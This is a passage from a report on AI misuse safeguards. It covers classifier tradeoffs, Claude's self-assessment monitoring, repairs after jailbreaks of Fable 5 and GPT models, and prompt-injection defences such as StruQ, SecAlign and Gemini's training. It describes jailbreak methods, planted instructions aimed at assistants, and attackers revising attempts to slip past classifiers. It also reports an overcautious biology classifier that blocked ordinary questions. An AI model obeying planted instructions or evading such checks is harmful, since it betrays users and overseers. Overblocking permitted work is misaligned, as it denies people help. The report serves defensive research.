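| Strictest | 99.9 | 325,000 | 0.03% |

Catching four more harmful exchanges means wrongly blocking 40,000 more harmless ones, and catching the last one almost every time means wrongly blocking another 280,000. Real scores won't follow neat curves, but whenever those of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap, a company can catch more harmful ones with the same classifier only by blocking more harmless ones. To improve both numbers at once, it needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

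Escalation helps because suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier instead of being refused immediately. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 exchanges a day in this example. Blocking them all would make the service too frustrating to use, while checking them again takes only some extra computing. A company can also make wrongly blocked requests less disruptive. OpenAI, for example, lets users retry blocked requests with a less capable model.

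Wrong blocks also affect some users more than others. Someone who asks for recipes may never see one, while a virologist may see several a week. A low average rate across all traffic can therefore hide poor service for the scientists and security engineers whose legitimate work most resembles what the classifiers are meant to block.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that a safeguard may need to be about as capable as the model it protects. Anthropic has addressed this since June 2026 by having Claude do the checking itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After Claude answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then briefly reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should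 review it, and whether Claude refused.

Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, so it only has to process an instruction and generate a few tokens to assess it. A separate classifier of the same size would have to read the whole conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, puts the added computing at less than 2%.

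On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both missed. The false-positive rate is 20 times the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's blocking system refuses requests. On 10 million harmless exchanges a day, it would produce 100,000 false alarms. That would be too many for blocking, but workable for a system that ranks conversations for later review and identifies accounts with many flags.

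Evidence suggests that more capable models make better guards. 凤凰网's article reports a test of models of four sizes, each with the false-positive rate held at 1%. The smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. If this continues, a guard that uses the main model will improve with each upgrade to that model, while a separate classifier will fall further behind until someone replaces it.

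O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment gives up the main advantage of an outside check. A small classifier may misunderstand a conversation, but a jailbreak that works on the main model won't necessarily work on the classifier. In self-assessment, the model judges a harmful answer using the same weights that produced it, with the jailbreak still in its context.

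Self-assessment can still work if a model can recognise a harmful request that it failed to refuse. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, found that this is common by asking models whether requests were harmful, then checking whether they answered the same requests anyway. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it had correctly called harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Recognising harm and refusing requests are partly separate abilities, so a jailbreak that defeats one may leave the other working.

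However, attackers can target both. When Anthropic used self-assessment to block answers immediately, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers who see a block can revise their attempt until one gets through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment silently and uses the results afterwards, so attackers get no such feedback. Self-assessment used this way works well for finding misuse but not for preventing the first harmful answer. O'Shei's objection therefore has force in the most important case, when attackers adapt.

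Self-assessment is partly a training fix and partly a deployment fix. Anthropic trained Claude to write the assessments, first by having it imitate a stronger model's and then through reinforcement learning, so the ability is in the weights. The hidden instruction and the review of flagged accounts are added at deployment.

### Attacks and harms outside the training examples

Like a model trained to refuse, a classifier learns from examples and can fail on requests that don't resemble them. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested specialised classifiers sold as safeguards, using three families of jailbreak and 11 categories of harm. It reports that they recognised some familiar attack patterns, but that detection rates were close to zero in some cases when the request used an unfamiliar disguise or none at all. The failures on undisguised requests show that these classifiers had learned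 what jailbreaks look like without learning what makes a request harmful. General-purpose language models did much better when asked whether a question was harmful.

Constitutional Classifiers start from descriptions of harmful content, which should make them less dependent on the form of an attack. In the 2025 test, they blocked over 95% of attacks kept out of training, which supports this. But those were still attacks that Anthropic's researchers had thought of or their software had generated. The weakness that led to the exchange classifier was a new kind of problem. No number of extra examples would have fixed it, because the output classifier lacked the information it needed.

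Government testers also found gaps of this kind. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's standard detection methods (CAISI is the US counterpart to AISI). Anthropic concluded that patching that one attack would not be enough, and used the finding to reconsider the structure of its safeguards.

Detecting new kinds of harm is a separate test from detecting known harms in new disguises. Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training data, then checked whether Claude still flagged them. According to 凤凰网's article, detection barely fell and stayed above 80% for fraud. The main model had presumably learned about fraud in pretraining, so it only needed to learn to report harm. A small classifier with less general knowledge would probably depend more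 on its training examples, though the test did not include one.

### Watching many requests at once

In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against the classifiers guarding leading commercial models, including Anthropic's. Defenders therefore need to watch for patterns across many requests as well as check each exchange separately.

The false-positive problem becomes much easier at this level. If the same 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 users who each make 20 a day, and wrong blocks occur at random, a harmless user has about a 1% chance of getting one on a given day. The chance of getting three or more is about one in 7 million, so this would happen to some harmless user about once every two weeks. Someone searching for a jailbreak may get three blocks within minutes. A rule that reviews any account with three blocks in a day would catch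 that person and affect almost no harmless users.

Wrong blocks aren't spread randomly across users. A virologist who gets several a week may sometimes get three in one day and trip the same rule, so a cluster of blocks shows a persistent interest in a subject but is weak evidence of intent. For this reason, OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as a coarse tool. It sends accounts that pass a risk threshold for deeper automated review, and some of them to a human reviewer. Depending on the findings, OpenAI may restrict the account, close it, or invite the user to apply for a trusted-access programme with looser limits.

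Patterns can also reveal misuse on a scale that no single exchange would suggest. Through self-assessment, Anthropic found one business customer whose traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US non-profit. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and sends the accounts with repeated high-risk flags to its safety team.

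This kind of monitoring works only if the company can tell which requests belong together. An attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and a business that builds on a model may send thousands of people's requests through a single account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the AI company from keeping their conversations, so it has no stored requests to compare. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers that has been in public testing since November 2026. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

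## Patching a live system after a new attack is found

Monitoring, outside testers and bug bounties all find attacks that work on a system already in use. The developer then has to repair the system while customers, and possibly attackers, keep using it. Speed is the main argument for making such repairs at deployment, but a fast repair does little good if it stops only the reported attack.

### From a report to a release

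Developers that describe their repairs follow roughly the same steps:

1. Someone reports an attack. Anthropic takes reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws, and has announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.
2. Engineers reproduce the attack on the current version of the system.
3. They judge how serious it is, which determines how fast they act and how much disruption to ordinary users they accept.
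4. They generate variants, because a classifier trained on one example may learn only that example's wording.
5. They retrain a classifier or the main model.
6. They test the result on the attack, on its variants and on harmless requests.
7. They release it and watch for the next failure.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, automates most of this for a guardrail it sells, as *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes. Its staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. To find harmful subjects that nobody has reported, software searches live traffic for conversations unlike the guardrail's training data. It turns each conversation x into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, φ(x), finds the 10 most similar training examples, and calculates

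s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

where x′ stands for each of the 10 examples in turn. A score near zero means that the guardrail trained on very similar text. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when compared with one another. It then groups them by similarity, and a person reviews any group with at least 30 members.

This search finds harmful requests only if they look unfamiliar. A request that resembles everyday traffic gets a low score, even if the user plans to misuse the answer.

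After a person confirms a problem, language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless. When the guardrail has missed a whole subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples all make legitimate requests on that subject, such as how to discourage gambling. The guardrail tends to either block too much or let too much through when a threat is unfamiliar, so the system checks which error it is making and concentrates the training data on that error.

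### Whether a patch covers the rest of the family

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a handful of successful attacks. They used six published jailbreak techniques against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a separate classifier that checked requests. For each technique, they had a language model write 1,000 imitations of the observed examples, aimed at other harmful requests. They used these imitations to build five kinds of patch, from text-matching rules to a retrained classifier. They then attacked each patched system with new examples of the same techniques and with altered versions that the patches had not covered.

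The retrained classifier did best. After training on one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of the same techniques by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. The altered versions kept 6.4% of their original success rate, compared with 0.4% for the unaltered ones, a 16-fold difference. Text-matching rules cut the success rate of the same techniques more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed.

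Writing more imitations per example helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. The retrained classifier refused few extra harmless requests. The test may understate how often it would refuse other harmless requests, because its training included harmless requests from the same collection that the researchers used to measure refusals.

The experiment is good evidence that one example can be enough to block most of a known family of attacks. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance and nobody studied the patched classifier to find a way round it. It also assumes that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. An attack that leaves no recognisable trace would never start the repair cycle.

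Later work confirms that guardrails need updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guardrail, and found that it blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain language but substantially fewer when the same requests were disguised using three unfamiliar jailbreak techniques. Sangfor's experience is more informative because it comes from a product in use. Over six rounds of updates, its guardrail learned to handle three new disguises and three new harmful subjects, outperforming guardrails up to five times its size that weren't updated. In two months, the automated system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

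Each of Sangfor's rounds of patching began with something the current guardrail had missed. The updated guardrail kept its general ability to screen requests, and the patches added protection against the families of attack Sangfor had seen, but the next family still got through until someone noticed it.

### How long each route takes

The documented times cover different amounts of work, so the table is a rough guide to scale, not a ranking.

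| Repair | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's guardrail, mostly by hand | 40 to 90 hours | One new threat |
| Sangfor's guardrail, automated | 16 to 24 hours | One new threat, with about 2 hours of human work |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier | 18 days | Government order to announcement, including official review |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | Several weeks | New rules, expert comments, retraining and tests |
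| GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch | More than a month | Tests by four private firms, with repairs along the way |

Some systems update on a schedule instead. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for new research on jailbreaks and stores a summary of the attack in each paper. Its owner chooses how often it searches, such as weekly or monthly. On a monthly schedule, an attacker could have weeks to use a published technique before the search found it, although the system also learns from its own results between searches.

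Comparable times for retraining a main model are harder to find because developers combine safety changes with many other changes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, 77 days after GPT-5.5, but that interval reflects the company's release plans as much as the time needed to fix a safety flaw.

The same pair of models shows how retraining can improve one safety measure and worsen another. For biology, OpenAI added training data where earlier models had refused too much or too little. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of the harmless test requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. In cybersecurity, compliance with OpenAI's policy on requests drawn from real use rose from 92.8% to 98.1%. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessor in many ways, so these changes can't all be due to the safety data. Putting a new classifier in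 front of the old model would not have changed the model's own scores.

A quick fix at deployment can also contain a problem until the next round of training. OpenAI used extra instructions to stop earlier coding agents from overwriting users' work, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and matched it on a measure that also required completing the task. Training roughly replaced the instructions but did not improve on them.

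### Fable 5, June to August 2026

The best-documented repair of a live system is that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. The two share a model, so Fable's general release depended on the safeguards around it. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, government bodies and private firms had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

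Claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 appeared within days. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions one from Amazon and one from another security researcher. Getting past the model's refusal would not have been enough, because separate classifiers can still block its answer. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave attackers no help specific to Mythos.

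Amazon's attack got answers past both the model's training and the classifiers. Fable 5 refused to review programs for security problems but would repair the same programs, which required finding the problems first. In one case it also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Withdrawal is the most drastic deployment-time fix. It stops unknown attacks as well as known ones, but a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

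The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic accepted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The engineering took at most the 18 days between the order and the announcement, which also included talks with officials and government tests of the new safeguards.

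In August, Anthropic fixed the opposite problem, a safeguard that blocked too much. It had launched Fable 5 with a broad classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because it expected this to be safer while it worked on a precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version, announced on 7 August, sends about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model, but it still diverts professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

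That sequence suggests that deployment-time fixes are useful because a company can release a crude check early and refine it later without changing the model. In this case, the crude check caused problems for doctors, students and patients with ordinary questions for about two months before it was refined.

### How serious the flaw was

According to CyberScoop, the US government was concerned that foreign adversaries could repeat what American researchers had done. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. Anthropic complained that the order gave no technical details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. After the repair, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted by Paubox, an email company).

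Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

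Many security professionals agreed, and dozens signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, who also signed, went further in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She argued that the behaviour was not a bypass at all, since defenders need models that repair code and test the repairs. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's paper, which gives her opinion particular weight. She noted that the other signatories had not read it, so the letter is better evidence about how defenders use these models than about what Amazon found.

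The dispute is over whether to judge a jailbreak by what its finders demonstrated or by what it might unlock. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. This is a sensible way to test whether a technique works, because the researchers know the right answers. But it can't show whether the same technique would have led Fable 5 to a flaw that no other model could find. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models therefore shows what Amazon obtained, but only partly answers the government's question about what a hostile state might have obtained with more time.

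Anthropic has since drafted a scale intended to make such disputes easier to settle. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic describes it, assessors score four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
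- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The total determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop and record level 0, no matter how easy or well known the technique is.

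The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour would get a 0 today.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably also get a 0, because weaker models could do the same things. But the technique was easy to use and soon became public. If someone had then used it to find a serious flaw that other models couldn't find, the capability score would have risen, and the technique's ease of use and public availability would have counted heavily. A severity rating based on the first demonstration can therefore be out of date within days.

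### What the 99% leaves out

Anthropic's new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases, but that result doesn't cover altered versions of the technique. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the retrained classifier also scored above 99% against an unchanged technique but did considerably worse when the attacks were altered. Anthropic's figure could fall in the same way, although Fable 5's classifiers are newer and belong to a larger set of safeguards.

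The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts behind the figure, how varied they were, or how much false positives increased. Readers would need all three to tell a precise repair from a classifier that simply blocks more coding requests, since either could stop 99% of the reported attacks. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make the remaining fraction of a percent less important than it seems.

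Government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the old safeguards had still let Amazon's technique through. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, eventually including universal ones.

### Whether retraining would have done better

Moussouris predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but this led to more refusals of ordinary coding work, as she had predicted. Retraining the main model might seem a better remedy, since it can interpret code far better than a small classifier can.

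An attacker and a defender can submit the same program with the same request. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same problem for phishing emails. If one in every 1,000 such requests comes from an attacker, blocking them all turns away 999 defenders for every attacker stopped. Neither retraining the model nor retraining a classifier can improve on this. Sangfor's method of pairing harmful examples with similar harmless ones can't help either, because the two examples in each pair would be identical.

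Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 partly avoid the problem by depending more on how hard a flaw is to find than on the user's motive, which the system usually can't determine. The classifiers should allow users to repair simple or already identified flaws. They should block users from writing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic would mostly like to allow searches for flaws that other tools can already find, but often blocks them as a precaution.

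This does give the main model an advantage. Applying such a rule requires recognising that a flaw is unusually hard to find, and a small classifier may not analyse the program well enough to do that. A retrained model could also repair a program while declining to demonstrate the exploit, whereas a classifier blocks the whole request.

However, a model that finds a rare and dangerous flaw but doesn't report it leaves its user exposed. Repairing the flaw reveals where it was, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a patch. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, objects that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so training it to withhold this help would have weakened Mythos for trusted defenders too, unless Anthropic maintained two sets of weights.

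Retraining would therefore probably have taken longer and met the same difficulty in most cases. For riskier work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, Anthropic accepts that the right response depends on who is asking and with what authority. It intends to block such requests until it can better limit access to people it has reason to trust. Until then, the blocks will also hinder defenders. After Fable 5's return, Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

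### Repairs to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's work with AISI involved much broader attacks than Amazon's did. AISI experts tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before its release in April 2026 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious request the company had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns.

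OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify whether the final version worked. Other outside red-teamers separately tested the final version and found that it blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and confirmed. OpenAI could therefore block known attacks, but these tests don't establish whether it had blocked AISI's.

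During testing of GPT-5.6, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked it again, succeeding each time. The four private firms began work on 3 June, about five weeks before launch, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before release.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a universal jailbreak | 6 hours | Often within hours, in every round |
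| OpenAI's response | Several updates to the safeguards | Repairs between rounds and before launch |
| State of the evidence at launch | AISI could not verify the final version | AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks |

These times can't show whether the safeguards improved between the two models, because AISI's privileged access to GPT-5.6's safeguards included immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which makes an attacker much faster. The repeated rounds are still more informative than a single test because they show that each repair closed the reported vulnerability, but experts with good access soon found another.

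Making models more capable is unlikely to stop jailbreaks by itself. Davies reports that a model's general capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks, and attributes improvements to engineering work on safety. That work includes both retraining and better outside checks. In earlier rounds of biology testing, OpenAI let AISI switch off selected safeguards and test the parts individually. Repeating an attack this way before and after a repair would show which layer stopped it and whether the model behind the new check was still as easy to jailbreak.

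## Protecting agents from planted instructions

An agent can act on instructions that strangers have planted in the material it reads. Safeguards against this attack, called prompt injection, protect the user, whereas refusals and misuse classifiers restrain the user.

Suppose Maria asks an assistant with access to her email and calendar to summarise her unread messages. One message is a garden centre's newsletter, which includes an instruction near the bottom for any AI assistant to add the spring sale to the reader's calendar. If the assistant adds the sale, it has obeyed the garden centre, although Maria asked only for a summary. This planted instruction is harmless, but a malicious sender could use the same weakness to obtain her private emails.

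*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) concludes that safety training and filters designed for jailbreaks cannot catch injections like this one. Developers want a chatbot to refuse a jailbreak, but refusing here would leave Maria without her summary. The assistant has to ignore the planted line in the newsletter and use the rest.

The mistake is possible because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text, as David C pointed out. *StruQ* compares this to early payphones, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. Someone with a toy whistle of the right pitch could make free calls until phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel.

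Publishing the weights also matters less here than for jailbreaks. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will remove its refusals, but Maria has no reason to remove a defence that protects her. A training-time fix therefore stays in her copy, although an attacker can download the same weights and practise attacks on them.

### Separate channels for orders and data

StruQ is designed to separate a language model's instructions from outside text, much as phone companies separated control signals from callers' voices. A program called the front end puts the instructions and the outside text in separate sections, with reserved markers between them, and deletes anything in the outside text that imitates a marker. Chen, Piet and colleagues then fine-tune a model on ordinary tasks, some of which have an extra instruction in the outside text, and train it to do the original task and ignore the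 extra instruction.

The front end is ordinary software, so an engineer can check that outside text never forges the boundary. There is no equivalent check that the model will respect the boundary, because it learned to do so from examples. On the Llama and Mistral models tested, fewer than 2% of hand-written attacks succeeded. Automated attacks succeeded more often on Llama, at 9% for TAP, in which a language model repeatedly revises the attack, and 58% for GCG, which uses the target model's weights. Without the defence, both succeeded 97% of the time.

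Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that StruQ's training makes the right answer more probable but never shows the model which answer to avoid. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, but a language model has countless possible answers, so the wrong one can remain likely.

SecAlign therefore trains on sets of three texts: an input x containing a planted instruction, an answer y₁ to the user's task, and an answer y₂ to the planted task. It minimises

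−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it. As in the activation probe, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. Both ratios equal 1 at the start, so the loss begins at log 2, about 0.69. It falls only when y₁ gains probability relative to y₂.

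Developers can make such examples without human labelling by taking any two tasks and planting one in the other's data. SecAlign reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to 0%. The strongest automated attack succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 3 8B, and automated attacks generally succeeded less than a quarter as often as they did against StruQ. The attackers could read the model's weights. SecAlign did not seem to make the model less useful.

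### A defence that stopped the agent from working

The usefulness result did not hold for agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to larger models and found that it badly damaged their ability to use tools. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model sometimes returned an empty answer.

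The researchers made two repairs. They moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data and used the model's own earlier answers, instead of an outdated model's, as training targets. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents.

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% |
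| Varied positions, old answers | 15.5% | 0% |
| Fixed position, own answers | 15.5% | 0% |
| Varied positions, own answers | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The 0% attack success rates in the middle rows mean little, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. With both repairs, the model completed more tasks than it had without a defence, and few attacks succeeded. On WASP, a web-browsing test, it completed 59.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 62.2% before training, and no attacker achieved their final goal.

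Some of the protection carried over to agent work, even though the training examples came from general tasks. But AgentDojo's attacks are static, and adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues later got past both Meta-SecAlign and StruQ.

### Retraining Gemini on attacks that worked

Google DeepMind tests each version of Gemini with automated attackers that try to make it leak private information. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes the tests and the training based on them. In a typical test, the user asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation, and planted text is meant to make the model send out the user's passport number. The attacker can't see the user's conversation, so one planted text has to work across many conversations. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, attackers found texts that worked in over 70% of test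 cases in every setting, and developing a successful one could cost less than $10.

The training for Gemini 2.5 had four steps:

1. Researchers generate varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. Automated attackers find planted texts that make the model leak the data.
3. For each success, the researchers add a warning to the prompt and collect the model's new answer. They keep answers that do the user's task and ignore the planted one.
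4. They fine-tune the model on the attacked conversations paired with these safe answers, and add further reinforcement learning.

The third step uses a deployment-time fix to produce training data. The researchers then tested the new model, without outside safeguards, against attackers that could adapt to it.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
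|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated attacks that used random-looking text, even with the calendar tool, which the researchers had left out of training. Attacks in ordinary language remained a serious problem. TAP needed 2,160 trial queries to develop a text that worked 94.6% of the time against the calendar assistant.

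In a static test on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. Even their adaptive test used the same three kinds of attack as the training, so it gives little evidence of how the model would handle other kinds.

The warning used to create the training data was surprisingly effective by itself. It followed the outside text and told the model not to reveal private information. On the calendar test, it held TAP's success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, far better than retraining did. But it also forbids disclosures that users sometimes want, such as sending their passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test, in which the attacker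 needs only one extra action, and may do worse against longer attacks.

### Browser agents and automated attackers

A browser agent may encounter planted text on any page it visits, and it can do most of what its user can do there. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. The attacker tests each idea in a simulator and sees the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the attack caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like this and released the new version to all Atlas users.

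Its successor, GPT-Red, trains alongside the models it attacks. It earns rewards for successful attacks, and the defending models earn rewards for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker's planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a public challenge, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The attacker also defeated nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

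OpenAI's older test, which used known attacks planted in connected apps, had given a very different impression. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that resistance scores for a series of smaller models rose from 56.1% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 99.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant, then stayed about the same. OpenAI has since retired the test because recent models all do well on it.

Training against GPT-Red has greatly improved resistance, at least to GPT-Red's own attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's resistance to GPT-Red's planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, an 18-fold drop in failures. If queries were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 queries would fall from 98% to 19%.

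Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way, by planting instructions in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for ignoring them. In November 2025, Anthropic published tests of its browser agent with and without outside safeguards, so we can compare the two kinds of fix. The attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
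|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 lowered the rate by about 40%, though safety training may not account for all of that. The improved safeguards, mainly better classifiers for planted text and a better response when they find it, lowered the rate by 80% or more on every model. The original safeguards had lowered it by only 5% to 22%. A deployment-time fix therefore made the larger difference here, but only after Anthropic had improved it. Known techniques may also favour classifiers, because developers can train classifiers to recognise them.

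Anthropic's 2026 results vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports how Opus 5, released in July, performed on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
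| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

In the computer-use test, the model operates programs through their windows and buttons. If each attack attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 78.6% success rate by the eighth attempt. They needed far more attempts, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

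Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but if 2% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 would find none about 7% of the time. Figures for the same model can differ greatly between tests. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for its browser agent with Opus 4.8 in internal tests that combine known techniques, while Gray Swan's test found 5.5% for the same model after 15 attempts. The first figure includes the product's safeguards, and the two tests used different attacks.

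### Attackers that learn from each failure

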